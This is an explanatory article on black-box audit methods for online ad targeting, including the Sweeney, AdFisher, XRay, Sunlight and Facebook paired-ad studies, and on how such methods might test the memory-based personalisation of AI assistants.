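# Black-box audits of ad targeting as a template for auditing AI systems that profile their users

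## What is a black-box audit, and which systems profile their users?

In a black-box audit, an outsider tests a computer system by choosing its inputs and observing its outputs, without seeing its code, data or model. Researchers have audited online advertising this way since the early 2010s, and later began auditing social media feeds and AI chatbots. They usually want to find out whether the system treats some people differently from others, and which characteristics of those people cause the difference.

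A profile is whatever a system stores or infers about a user and can use to choose what that user gets, such as a declared age, a list of websites visited, or a note that the person is vegetarian. A profiling effect is a difference in output caused by a difference in the profile. Causation is hard to establish because two people may see different ads for other reasons. They may have looked an hour apart, or the advertiser's budget may have run out between their visits. So researchers build synthetic accounts (accounts or browsers they run themselves to imitate users, often called "sock puppets" in the literature), make them alike in every respect but one, and compare what each gets.

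### From landlords to software

The idea comes from tests of landlords and employers. According to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a paired test, two testers who present matching details but differ in race ask about the same flat, and the researchers compare the answers. The paper proposed using audit studies on online platforms.

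In 2003 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported a test in which they mailed employers résumés that were virtually identical except for the name. Résumés with names common among white Americans received 50 percent more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans. *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) later used those names to test Google's ads.

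Letters make a cleaner test than actors do. Two actors always differ in more than race, and an actor who expects a landlord to discriminate may unintentionally cause it. In a letter, the researcher can change the name and leave every other word the same. A synthetic account is more like a résumé than an actor in this respect. Researchers also deliberately keep audit studies simple because the results may end up in court. They assign the names by something like a coin toss and report plain percentages.

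A housing audit estimates how common discrimination is among many landlords, and no single landlord matters much to the result. But an audit of a search engine is in practice an audit of one company, which can be expected to oppose it. When Sandvig and colleagues wrote, Google's share of searches was as high as 98 percent in some countries.

### Five ways to audit a platform

Sandvig and colleagues set out five designs, which differ mainly in how much the researcher controls.

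In a code audit, the researcher reads the algorithm itself, so it is not a black-box audit. American Airlines owned SABRE, the system that many travel agents used to book flights, and ranked its own flights above better ones from competitors. In 1984 US regulators set a precedent for code audits by ordering reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria and the weight of each. Sandvig and colleagues doubt that a code audit would work for a modern platform. Companies guard their code as a trade secret, and spammers would exploit it if it became public. Reading the code may not help much either, because what an algorithm does depends on the data it runs on. After Reddit published most of its ranking code, expert programmers still argued in public about what one part of it did.

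A user survey collects what ordinary people did and saw on a platform, without testing the platform directly. Its main strength is that the profiles are real, but the researcher controls none of them, so if poorer users get worse search results, many things could be the cause. The sample also has to include enough of the people who might face discrimination. Participants misremember too, and on some questions self-reports have been wrong up to half the time. Browser plug-ins and screenshots avoid the memory problem, but people are still reluctant to share searches about their health or debts.

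Scraping means using a program to send a platform many requests and record the responses. A journalist at *The Atlantic* worked through Netflix's web addresses this way and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film. Scraping is a good way to find out what a platform publishes, but it is poorly suited to showing whom the platform treats worse, because the researcher controls the requests without behaving like a user or assigning anything at random.

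Synthetic accounts let the researcher control the profile. A program can assign traits to the accounts at random, including traits that real people may not want to discuss, such as HIV status or poverty. However, the platform may detect that the accounts are fake. They also put false data into a live system, usually against its terms of service. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues thought this would probably create problems under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law.

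In the last design, paid workers or volunteers do by hand what the program would have done. This is much less likely to break the law, because a real person is using a real account. However, recruits cost money, and if they use their own accounts, their existing histories may affect the results.

Sandvig and colleagues saw the most promise in recruited users and expected legal trouble to rule out synthetic accounts in most important cases. That forecast has not held up well, since researchers kept using synthetic accounts, for example with AdFisher, a tool that automates such experiments on Google's ads. They apparently considered control over the profile worth the legal risk.

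### Why advertising came early

Researchers audited pricing shortly before they audited advertising. An online *list of algorithm audits* includes a 2012 study by Mikians and colleagues that used synthetic accounts to look for price discrimination. But ads suited the method unusually well, and Sweeney's study shows why.

Unlike a printed newspaper, a website can show each visitor a different ad, so an auditor can compare what different visitors see. The ads Sweeney studied on sites other than Google's carried the banner "Ads by Google", so it was clear where they began. No search returned more than three of them. Advertisers wrote them from a small set of templates, so she could sort them by whether they contained a given word.

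In September and October 2012, Sweeney searched for the full names of 2,184 real people on Google.com and on Reuters.com, a news site that carried Google's ads. She chose people whose first names were strongly associated with Black or white babies in birth records. Many of the ads came from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records, and some of those suggested that the person had a criminal past. On Reuters.com, 60 percent of the company's 488 ads for the Black-identifying names contained the word "arrest", compared with 48 percent of its 638 ads for the white-identifying names. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The ads containing "arrest" appeared whether or not the company held an arrest record for the name.

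Sweeney did not establish the cause. The advertiser might have supplied different texts for different names, or Google's software might have learned from readers' clicks. She also cleared the browser's cookies (the small files by which a site recognises a returning browser) before each search, so she varied only the person searched for, not the person searching. By the definition above, she found a difference between queries rather than a profiling effect. The distinction matters more with chatbots, where a user can mention a trait in the question or the system may already have it stored.

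### How ad networks and feeds learn about a user

An ad network fills the ad spaces on other companies' websites. When Sweeney studied Google's network, these websites ran Google software that sent Google information about the current reader. Advertisers had already submitted the searches they wanted to match, one or more versions of their ad, and a bid for how much they would pay per click. Google immediately ran an auction and usually placed the ad with the highest bid first. If an ad had several versions, the software gradually favoured the one that drew the most clicks. Networks can often use browsing history, location and shopping behaviour as well. Users' settings can also affect targeting. Microsoft, for instance, lets users turn off personalised advertising across all its services.

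A recommender feed, such as the timeline on X or the home page of YouTube, picks and orders posts for each user. It relies mostly on the user's behaviour, such as whom they follow, what they click and how long they watch. Much of that behaviour is a reaction to posts the feed showed them earlier, so the feed helps shape the profile it later uses. Outsiders may also have less information about how feeds are personalised than they once did. Facebook's privacy policy used to list factors that influence the personalisation of its Feed, but Meta has removed them, according to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*.

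### How AI assistants learn about a user

An AI assistant is a chatbot product that a company builds on a language model, plus any memory, settings and ads the company adds. The simplest way for an assistant to learn about a user is from what the user types into the current chat. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from the autumn of 2026, lists other sources: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing guidance that the user writes), files, and content from connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI says that ChatGPT also infers an approximate location from the network address, and that a location in memory may influence search results. Sharing the device's location is optional and off by default.

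When ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024, it saved things mainly when the user gave a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. Since April 2025, a background process has also drawn on past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announces a 2026 version of that process, gives a clear example of how profiling can change an answer. A user asks what to buy to get automatic flash exposure in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out what fits. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and flash units and recommends one part by its product number. OpenAI chose the example, so it doesn't show how often memory changes an answer or by how much.

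ChatGPT seems to store most memories about its users without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 real users and found that the system had created 96 percent of them on its own. Of all the entries, 28 percent held personal data as EU law defines it, and 52 percent held psychological insights about the user. The sample is small, but an auditor who uses a synthetic account to tell a chatbot three facts cannot assume that the stored profile contains exactly those three facts. The auditor also cannot simply look up the full profile, because OpenAI warns that the memory summary leaves things out and that the list of sources under an answer may not show every factor behind it.

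The other large assistants have similar features with different defaults, which matter when designing a test. Anthropic's Claude has memory on by default for individual users and saves topics during a chat, but it does not save health, race, religion or politics unless the user opts in, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude might therefore have no record of a religion that a synthetic user mentioned in an earlier chat. Outsiders could also test Microsoft's claim, made in an August 2026 FAQ, that it designed its assistant, Copilot, not to personalise on age, gender, race or political views, nor on health outside a separate health feature.

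Google's assistant, Gemini, can use custom instructions, past chats and data from Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced the link to those apps for US users in January. By July, according to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, the company was extending it to most of the world, but not to the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria. Users choose which apps to connect. Google says they can also have Gemini redo a personalised answer without personalisation, which lets anyone roughly compare the two.

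At some companies the assistant, the feed and the ad business share data about users, so the assistant can have a profile of someone who has never chatted with it. Microsoft can use a person's activity on Bing, Edge and MSN to personalise Copilot, and Copilot chats to personalise the other three. Meta does much the same. MediaPost's *Meta's AI Assistant Makes Recommendations Based On 'Memory'* relays the company's example of a user who lists a home town on Facebook, watches short videos of country singers and has mentioned a partner and two young kids. Meta AI might suggest tickets for that weekend to this user.

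Ads inside assistants have mostly kept their old form. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, reviewed the companies' public documents in May 2026 and found that the main services selling ads labelled them and kept them visibly separate from the generated answer, as OpenAI does below ChatGPT's responses. An auditor can count these ads much as Sweeney did. Posts in a feed can also be counted, but two accounts that start out identical diverge as soon as they react to different posts. A written answer has no slots or templates to count, and its wording can change from one run to the next for the same user. It could favour a product by emphasising it or leaving out a rival, and a reader would have to know what the answer would otherwise have been to notice. Which parts of the ad experiment still work when the output is a feed or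 a free-text answer?

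## How does an experiment with synthetic users show that a profile changes the output?

Two new browsers that load the same news page at the same moment often get different ads, even though Google has no reason to tell their users apart. So if an auditor sets one account's gender to male and another's to female and their ads differ, that is weak evidence that the gender setting caused the difference. The auditor has to show that ads differ more between the two profiles than between accounts with the same profile.

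In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015) used AdFisher, a tool that runs large groups of synthetic accounts and calculates how often chance alone would separate the groups at least as well as observed. In 2014 they ran 21 experiments on Google's ads, using 17,370 accounts that collected over 600,000 ads. Researchers still audit ads in much the same way. For example, *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) paired TikTok accounts posing as 16- and 17-year-olds with accounts posing as 20- and 21-year-olds.

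### Why "does it use this information?" is a question about causes

The reasoning behind AdFisher comes from computer security, where researchers have long asked whether secret information that enters a program can affect what an untrusted user sees. If it cannot, the program has "noninterference", which means that changing only the secret inputs does not change the public outputs (or, in a program with some randomness, their probabilities). Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, noticed that an ad auditor asks the same question, with the user's gender or browsing history as the secret input and the ads as the public output.

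Security researchers usually test whether a program uses a piece of information by reading its code or by running it repeatedly from the same starting state. Outsiders can't do this with Google, because they can't see its code or return it to its earlier state after a test. Tschantz and colleagues also prove that no black-box analysis can establish with certainty that a system uses a piece of information, because a system that ignores its inputs and returns a fixed sequence of outputs could have produced whatever the auditor saw.

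Auditors can still get evidence that makes the conclusion very likely by using the methods of experimental science. Tschantz and colleagues prove that a system lacks noninterference exactly when the secret input has a causal effect on the public output. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definition of an effect. Let X be the attribute, Y the ads and Z the other inputs. X has an effect on Y if, with Z held fixed, setting X to some value x₁ gives different probabilities for the various ads than setting it to another value x₂. Comparing real men with real women would not meet this definition, because nobody has set X and the two groups differ in many other ways.

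The paper explains the method with a drug experiment on mice. A scientist can never see what happens to the same mouse both with and without the drug. So she randomly picks which of many mice get the drug and treats them all alike otherwise. If every treated mouse dies and every untreated mouse lives, she might have happened to pick exactly the mice that were going to die anyway, but because she picked at random, she can calculate how unlikely that is.

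In an ad audit, the experimental unit is the browser, as the mouse is in a lab experiment. Google cannot be the unit because there is only one Google, and individual ads cannot be because the ads shown to one browser are not independent of each other. The auditor also cannot control the advertisers, so the experiment tests Google and its advertisers together, and a positive result does not show which of them caused the difference.

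### How AdFisher runs an experiment

AdFisher starts each synthetic account as a Firefox browser with no history or cookies. All the browsers run on one machine, so they share a location, a network address and an operating system. The tool randomly assigns half of them to each group and then applies the treatment, the one difference the researcher introduces between the groups.

Some treatments change a setting, such as the gender on Google's Ad Settings, a page where users could see and edit the interests and demographics Google had inferred about them. In other treatments, AdFisher visits a list of websites. To simulate an interest in a subject, the researchers usually took the top 100 sites on it from Alexa, a company that ranked websites by traffic. If only one group has sites to visit, the other group waits. Browsers running at the same time start collecting ads only after all of them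 have finished their treatments, so the time of day cannot explain a difference between the groups.

Each browser then loads a news page ten times and records Google's text ads. The researchers mostly used the *Times of India* because it showed five such ads per load, more than any other suitable site they found. That gives up to 50 ads per browser. AdFisher never clicks on an ad, since advertisers pay for clicks. Datta and colleagues estimate that their experiments cost the industry about $400 in total.

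The machine used for the AdFisher experiments could run only ten browsers at once. Ten accounts are too few to find a subtle effect, and accounts that run a day later face a different set of ads. AdFisher therefore runs near-identical accounts in simultaneous batches, called blocks, and compares accounts only within each block. In every block, five accounts get one treatment and five get the other. Most of the experiments used 100 blocks, or 1,000 accounts, and many of these took about two days.

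The auditor also has to choose a test statistic, a single number that measures how far apart the outputs of the two groups are. It is easy to pick a bad one. In 20 trial runs, Tschantz and colleagues had half of the browsers visit websites about cars. When they counted the car-related ads in each group, they found a significant difference in 18 of the runs. When they used the same data but counted the browsers that saw at least one such ad, they found no significant difference in any run.

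Counting keywords also requires the auditor to guess in advance which ads will differ. AdFisher can instead choose a statistic automatically by training a classifier, a program that learns to predict an account's group from the ads it received. AdFisher counts how often each account received each ad, identifying ads by their title and web address. Logistic regression, a standard method, then gives each ad a weight. The classifier multiplies each of an account's counts by that ad's weight and adds up the results, and the sign of the total determines the predicted group.

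AdFisher trains its classifier on the first 90 percent of the data and tests it on the last 10 percent. The test statistic is the number of accounts in that last part that it classifies correctly, which should be about half if the treatment had no effect. The test data must be kept separate because a classifier trained on hundreds of ads will always find something that separates the accounts it learned from, such as an ad that happened to reach only the male ones. A coincidence like that is unlikely to hold up in new accounts.

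### How likely is the result by chance?

To find out whether the classifier did better than luck would allow, AdFisher uses a permutation test. This is a significance test that reshuffles the group labels many times and asks how often chance gives as large a difference as the one observed. If the treatment had no effect, each account would have received the same ads whichever group it had landed in. The labels would then mean nothing, and any other way of dealing them out would have been just as likely. The p-value is the share of all these possible assignments that give a test statistic at least as large as the real one:

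p = (1 / |A|) × Σ I[ s(y) ≤ s(a(y)) ], summed over every assignment a in A

Here A is the set of assignments that the random draw could have produced, and |A| is the size of that set. The symbol y stands for the data with their real labels, a(y) is the same data with the labels reshuffled, and s is the test statistic. I[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

In a hypothetical experiment, four accounts visit car websites while four others wait. The first group then sees 9, 8, 7 and 3 car ads, and the second sees 4, 2, 1 and 0. The test statistic is the first group's total minus the second's, which is 27 − 7 = 20. There are 70 ways to choose four accounts out of eight, and only one gives a larger difference, the one that swaps the account with 3 ads for the account with 4. Counting the real assignment as well, two of the 70 give a difference of at least 20, so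 p = 2/70, or about 0.029, which is below the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. If every account in the first group had seen more car ads than every account in the second, p would have been 1/70, or about 0.014, the lowest value possible with eight accounts split this way.

Blocks reduce the number of possible assignments. Suppose the same eight accounts had run as four pairs on four different days, with one account in each pair visiting the car sites. Labels could then swap only within a pair, so there would be 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 assignments, and the smallest possible p would be 1/16, or 0.0625. Four pairs could never produce a significant result, however different the ads were. A fifth pair would lower the minimum to 1/32. An earlier study of Google's ads by Guha and colleagues had a similar problem. It compared three browsers, two with the same profile and one with a different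 one, and Tschantz and colleagues calculate that p could not have fallen below about 0.17.

A full AdFisher experiment has too many possible assignments for any computer to go through, so AdFisher tries a million at random. One block of ten allows 252 assignments, and the last 10 percent of the experiment contains ten blocks, which makes roughly 10²⁴ combinations.

In AdFisher's best-known experiment, on gender and job ads, the classifier classified 93 of the 100 accounts correctly, and the reported p-value was 0.0000053. AdFisher reports this value when none of the million reshuffles does as well as the real assignment. Reporting zero would be wrong because the real assignment is itself one of the possible ones. AdFisher reports the upper end of a 99 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the largest p consistent with no reshuffle doing as well. If the true share of assignments that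 do as well were p, the chance of a million misses in a row would be (1 − p)^1,000,000. Setting this to 0.005, half of the remaining one percent because the interval has two ends, gives p ≈ 0.0000053.

*Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) reports that many software packages give a p-value of zero when no reshuffle matches or beats the real result. A simpler remedy than AdFisher's is to use (b + 1)/(w + 1), where w is the number of reshuffles and b is the number that match or beat the real result. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives conditions under which this is the exact p-value. Here it would be about 0.000001, so AdFisher's figure of 0.0000053 is more cautious. Seven of the 21 experiments have that same AdFisher p-value, with accuracies from 65 to 98 percent. It is the lowest value that a million reshuffles can give under AdFisher's method, so it doesn't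 show which effect was largest.

With a cutoff of 0.05, about one in 20 experiments will look significant even if the treatments have no effect, and Datta and colleagues ran 21. They therefore grouped the experiments by the question they addressed and applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction within each group. The correction orders the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on. The first result above 0.05 and all later ones count as not significant. One experiment had an uncorrected p-value of 0.0075, the fifth smallest of eight, so it was multiplied by four and stayed significant at 0.03. Another had an uncorrected p-value of 0.041, which rose to 0.123 and was no longer significant.

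### Why the usual tests give false alarms

Most textbook statistical tests assume independent observations, but ads are not independent, because one ad can help predict the next. Tschantz and colleagues compared a browser running alone with one running beside seven others. In all four comparisons, the lone browser saw a wider variety of ads (37 different ads against 25 in the first). In another experiment, two browsers reloaded a *Chicago Tribune* page 200 times, a minute apart, and each received certain kinds of ads for a while and then other kinds. So 50 ads in one browser provide far less evidence than 50 independent observations.

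To see how much harm this does, Tschantz and colleagues repeated their 20 car runs without sending any browser to a car site. Both groups now had the same treatment, so any significant difference was a false alarm, and about one run in 20 should produce a false alarm. The permutation test produced one false alarm with each of the three test statistics they tried. The chi-squared test, a standard test that here treated every ad as independent, produced 12.

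The chi-squared test also gave p-values that were far too small when there was a real effect. In one run with only ten browsers, the p-value was about 3 in 10³³, while a permutation test on ten browsers cannot go below 1/252. The permutation test avoids the problem because it assumes only that the browsers were assigned at random, which the auditor can ensure.

Sweeney used the chi-squared test in her study of names and arrest ads. She was less exposed to the problem because she opened a new browser for each search and never saw more than one of the company's ads at a time. But her searches still shared an advertiser and its budget, and Tschantz and colleagues note that she gave no details of how she allocated names to browsers over the month. They don't dispute her finding, and neither point gives much reason to doubt it, but both are reasons to take the odds she reported less literally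 than AdFisher's.

### The job ads

In a May 2014 experiment on gender, AdFisher set the gender to female for 500 accounts and to male for another 500. It then used all 1,000 to visit the top 100 employment sites and collect ads from the *Times of India*. The two ads that the classifier weighted most heavily as signs of a male account both came from one career-coaching service, which advertised "$200k+" executive jobs. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male accounts and 318 times to the female ones. The more common of the two reached 402 male accounts and 60 female ones.

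No ad was a comparably strong indicator of a female account. The best were ads for a general job site and for a car dealer's parts service, and each reached just six female accounts, so almost the whole result depended on a single advertiser.

In July the researchers repeated the experiment, and the classifier got only 55 percent right (p = 0.20). The coaching service's ads had appeared 2,170 times in May but appeared only 48 times in July. The table below gives the accuracy for this and most of the other experiments. An asterisk marks results that were significant after correction, and a dash means there was no such experiment.

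| What differed between the two groups | *Times of India*, May | *Times of India*, July | *Guardian*, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender setting, after visiting job sites | 93%* | 55% | 57% |
| Gender setting only | 48% | – | – |
| Visits to substance-abuse sites | 81%* | 98%* | 62%* |
| Visits to disability sites | 75%* | – | – |
| Visits to mental-disorder sites | 59% | – | – |
| Visits to infertility sites | 57% | – | – |
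| Visits to adult sites | 52% | – | – |
| Opting out of tracking | 83%* | – | – |
| Removing an interest in dating | 74%* | 59% | – |
| Removing an interest in weight loss | 60% | 52% | – |

The bias may still have been present in July, since all 48 of the remaining ads went to male accounts. But only 15 accounts saw them, so the 100 accounts that AdFisher used for testing probably included just one or two of those, which left the classifier with almost no relevant data. Datta and colleagues think that a longer experiment might have detected a difference.

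A narrower test might also have worked. If gender had made no difference, the chance that all 15 accounts would be male would have been less than 1 in 30,000. The advertiser had already stood out in the May data, but the researchers did not plan this comparison before they saw the July data, so the result is only suggestive.

The May result is still strong evidence that changing the gender setting changed the ads on that site in that month. It is poor evidence about Google's ads in general, and Datta and colleagues say they don't claim the finding generalises. Ad campaigns begin and end all the time, so an auditor who finds an effect like this should probably repeat the experiment within days, while the same advertisers are still buying.

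### The rehab ads and the settings page

The substance-abuse experiment held up much better. Half of the accounts visited the top 100 sites on the subject while the other half waited, and then all of them collected ads. The first group saw ads for Watershed, a drug and alcohol rehabilitation centre, 3,309 times, or 16 percent of all the ads they got, and the second group never saw one. Yet the Ad Settings page, where a user would go to find out what Google was using, was still blank for all 500 accounts in the first group.

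A significant difference appeared again in July, on the *Guardian*'s site, and in a version where all the accounts first visited the ten most popular US websites. Datta and colleagues suspect remarketing, in which an advertiser pays to reach people who have already visited its website. Watershed's site was among the 100 the accounts visited. Remarketing might also explain why the result was so stable, since it needed only one advertiser to keep paying to reach its past visitors.

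If the ads came from remarketing, Google may have recorded only that the browser had visited Watershed's site, without inferring anything about drugs. Because the treatment was a list of 100 websites, the experiment cannot separate the subject of the pages from everything else about them. Even if Google inferred nothing about drugs, that may not reassure the user, because ads for a rehab clinic on a shared computer are revealing whatever the mechanism. Google's policy prohibited remarketing based on health information. By July 2015 Google had begun to highlight this limitation on the settings page, according to Spice (2015), *Questioning the Fairness of Targeting Ads Online*, a Carnegie Mellon press release.

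Visits to websites about disability had a similar effect. The accounts that made them saw 1,076 ads for a disability exhibition, whose site was again on the list, and the control group saw none. This time Google added interests to the settings page, but none were directly related to disability.

The researchers also tested whether the page gave users any control. Opting out of tracking changed the ads, and so did removing an interest in dating, at least in May. In the dating test, two groups of accounts visited a dating website that caused Google to list the interest, and one group then deleted it. The accounts that kept the interest saw an ad titled "Are You Single?" 2,433 times, and those that had deleted it saw it 78 times.

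In July the original website no longer triggered the interest, so the researchers used two others. The classifier found no significant difference among 900 accounts, but a separate experiment that month, with the same two websites and only 100 accounts, did find one. The researchers had decided beforehand to count ads that contained "dating", "romance" or "relationship". The group that kept the interest received 109 of these ads, and the group that removed it received 34. The result was barely significant after correction (p = 0.0456), but it suggests that an auditor who knows what to look for can do better with a simple count than with a classifier that searches for any difference.

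Removing an interest in weight loss had no significant effect in any of four attempts. In one of them, the accounts that had removed it saw slightly more ads with the word "fitness".

### What such a test can prove

A permutation test can give strong evidence of a difference, but not of its absence, so whether an audit can confirm or refute a company's claim depends on the kind of claim. If the company says that it treats men and women alike, or that its settings page shows everything it uses to choose ads, one significant difference can refute the claim, but no number of experiments can confirm it.

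If the company says that changing a setting affects the ads, a significant difference confirms the claim for that setting. Finding no difference does not refute it, because the network may not have had any relevant ads to show or withhold. Claims that predict a direction are the easiest to test. If removing an interest is supposed to reduce the number of ads about it, a significant fall confirms the claim and a significant rise refutes it.

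Tschantz and colleagues also prove that no black-box analysis can show for certain that a system ignores a piece of information. A system that has treated every account alike so far may still react to the next thing the auditor tries. To rule that out, the auditor would have to try every possible input and compare the outputs in every possible way.

An experiment can also miss an effect for more ordinary reasons. Before they settled on the *Times of India*, Tschantz and colleagues tried Fox News, which also carried Google's ads, and found no effects. An experiment may also be too short. When they had two browsers repeatedly visit the sites most popular with women and with men, Google took about 30 hours to infer a gender. If an auditor had visited the same sites for one evening and then compared the ads, they would probably have found nothing and might have concluded that Google did not infer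 gender from browsing. Google could also notice that many browsers share one network address and stop personalising their ads.

An auditor can make a null result more informative by first calculating how large an effect the experiment would probably detect. If the experiment then finds no effect, the auditor can fairly report that an effect of that size was unlikely on that site in that week. Datta and colleagues make no such claim for AdFisher, and warn that it might fail to detect some uses of information. So the 57 percent accuracy for infertility websites does not show that visits to them had no effect on Google's ads.

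### Testing hundreds of inputs at once

AdFisher needs a new experiment for each treatment. That works for gender, but an auditor who wants to know which of 300 emails in an inbox triggers which ad would need 300 experiments, which is impractical. *XRay* (Lécuyer, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2014) instead creates a set of extra accounts and places each email in a random selection of them, so that every account has a different but overlapping mix. If an ad appears in many accounts that contain a certain email and rarely in the others, that email is probably the trigger.

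This takes few accounts, because each account that sees the ad makes the emails it lacks less likely to be the trigger, and the list of candidates shrinks quickly. Under some simplifying assumptions, the number of accounts needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of emails, so going from 100 emails to 10,000 would double it. On Gmail, Amazon and YouTube, between 80 and 90 percent of the links that XRay reported were correct, and it found a similar share of the links that existed.

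XRay has trouble with inputs that resemble each other. If several emails about a Caribbean holiday all attract the same ad, the accounts that see the ad may have no single email in common. In a test on Amazon, the share of links that XRay found fell from 97 to 30 percent when products were similar. XRay handles this by putting similar inputs into the same accounts and treating them as a group.

XRay looks for correlations and gives no p-value for any single link, so an auditor cannot tell which of its findings to trust. *Sunlight* (Lecuyer, Spahn and colleagues, 2015) gives a separate p-value for each ad. Like AdFisher, it forms its hypotheses on one part of the data, tests them on another and corrects for the number of tests. AdFisher's p-value in the gender experiment, however, applies to all the ads together, and the researchers picked out the coaching service afterwards from the weights.

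In the autumn of 2014, the Sunlight researchers sent more than 300 emails to 119 Gmail accounts. Each account had a 20 percent chance of getting each email. The researchers collected ads for 33 days, until Google stopped showing them in Gmail. Sunlight classified 2,890 of the 19,543 different ads as targeted. Some of these were linked to emails about health, race, religion, sexual orientation or money troubles, although Google said on a Gmail help page that it did not target ads on such information.

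Sunlight assigned emails to accounts at random, so these links can be read as causal and not just as correlations. However, its p-values assume that the ads in one account are independent of those in another, an assumption that Tschantz and colleagues found hard to defend. The Sunlight researchers knowingly accepted it because tests without it take far more computing and detect less. They recommend a follow-up investigation of anything Sunlight finds.

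The more hypotheses an auditor tests on the same data, the stricter the correction has to be. In Sunlight's largest experiment, on ads across the web, 75 percent of the hypotheses had a p-value below 0.05 before correction, but only 21 percent did after the Holm-Bonferroni correction. A milder correction, which allows an average of 5 percent false findings among those accepted, left 46 percent. Sunlight's results on Amazon were also conservative. The researchers could check them because Amazon tells users why it recommends a product. Every link Sunlight reported there was correct, but it found only 46 percent of the actual links. XRay found 78 percent, but about a fifth of the links it reported were wrong. An auditor with no particular suspicion could start with a broad search like these and then run an AdFisher experiment on whatever looks worst.

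## When two groups see different ads, who is responsible?

Datta and colleagues used AdFisher to show that an account's gender setting changed how often it received ads for highly paid jobs. But they write that they "cannot determine who caused these findings", because they could see little of the ad system, which includes Google, advertisers, websites and users.

The difference has several possible explanations. The career-coaching service that placed the ads may have asked Google to show them mainly to men. Other advertisers may have bid more to reach women, so that the service lost most of the auctions for female accounts. Google's software may have predicted that men were more likely to click. It could not have learned this from AdFisher's accounts, which never clicked on an ad, but it may have learned it from the clicks of real men and women.

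*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) adds the advertiser's objective to the list. On Facebook and LinkedIn, an advertiser can ask the platform to maximize how many people see an ad ("reach") or how many act on it, for example by applying for the job ("conversion"). If men and women respond at different rates, the conversion objective can skew the audience without anyone mentioning gender.

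The cause of the skew matters legally. *Discrimination in Online Advertising* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2018) examines how US law applies to job ads when several parties may have contributed to the discrimination. The law forbids job ads that indicate a preference based on a protected characteristic such as sex, but it is unclear whether this ban applies to ad platforms at all. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also gives online services broad immunity for content that others supply. As Imana and colleagues summarise the analysis, Section 230 may protect a platform that carries out an advertiser's request, but perhaps not one whose own algorithms are the whole cause of the skew.

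Facebook argued in court that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". An experiment could test that claim by separating the platform's part in deciding who sees an ad from the advertiser's.

### How paired ads isolate the platform

Auditors can rule out the advertiser as the cause by placing the ads themselves. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) did this on Facebook in *Discrimination through optimization*, using paired ads that ran at the same time with the same target audience and budget.

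The auditor first chooses the audience. Facebook lets advertisers upload a list of names, addresses or phone numbers, which it matches to accounts. Only people on the list are eligible to see the ad, and the auditor can put equal numbers of men and women on the list. Next, the auditor writes two different ads, such as one for a lumberjack job and one for a taxi-driving job, and starts them at the same time with the same objective.

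Whenever someone opens Facebook, the platform runs an auction among all the ads aimed at that person. The result depends on the bids, Facebook's estimate of how likely the person is to respond to each ad, and its rating of each ad's quality. Facebook normally places the bids itself, within the advertiser's budget. Afterwards it reports how many men and women each ad reached.

If the lumberjack ad reaches mostly men, that alone doesn't show that the platform steered it toward them. More men may have been online that day, or rival advertisers may have bid more for women. Both would affect the taxi ad too, because the two ads were open to the same people and faced the same rivals. So the auditor compares the ads with each other, not with an even split. If both audiences are 60 percent men, there is no sign that the platform steered the ads differently. If one is 90 percent men and the other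 60, the difference comes from how the platform handled the ads' content.

This design uses real people instead of synthetic accounts, so the auditor doesn't have to imitate a user or break a platform's rules against fake accounts. The platform uses profiles it has built from real behaviour. In *Measuring the Harms of Personalization through Advertising*, Ali (2023) points out that advertising is unusual among personalised systems because an outsider can specify the audience.

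In a paired-ads audit, the auditor gives up control of the profile. AdFisher assigned each account's gender at random, but a paired-ads audit studies men and women who also differ in many other ways. It can therefore show that Facebook steered an ad towards men, but not that Facebook used their gender to do it. Facebook's software might have used the pages they liked instead.

### Job and housing ads on Facebook

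Ali and colleagues spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads, first testing how competition between advertisers affects who sees an ad. In an earlier field test, Lambrecht and Tucker had found that an ad for science and technology careers reached more men than women, although women were more likely to click. They suspected that this was because women were more expensive to reach. Ali and colleagues ran one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55 percent of the people it reached with the smallest budgets and under 45 percent with the largest. So an advertiser can end up with a mostly male audience just by setting a low budget, and an auditor who gave two ads different budgets might mistake the effect of the budgets for an effect of the platform's predictions.

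With the budget fixed, an ad's content still made a large difference to who saw it. The audience for a bodybuilding ad was over 75 percent men on average, and the audience for a cosmetics ad was over 90 percent women. When the researchers removed the text and pictures and left only the links, the two audiences were 48 and 40 percent male. Putting the text back changed little, but putting the picture back restored almost the whole gap.

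To check whether Facebook was just reacting to the first people who clicked, the researchers swapped the pictures between two running ads after about six and a half hours. The gender split reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often men and women clicked.

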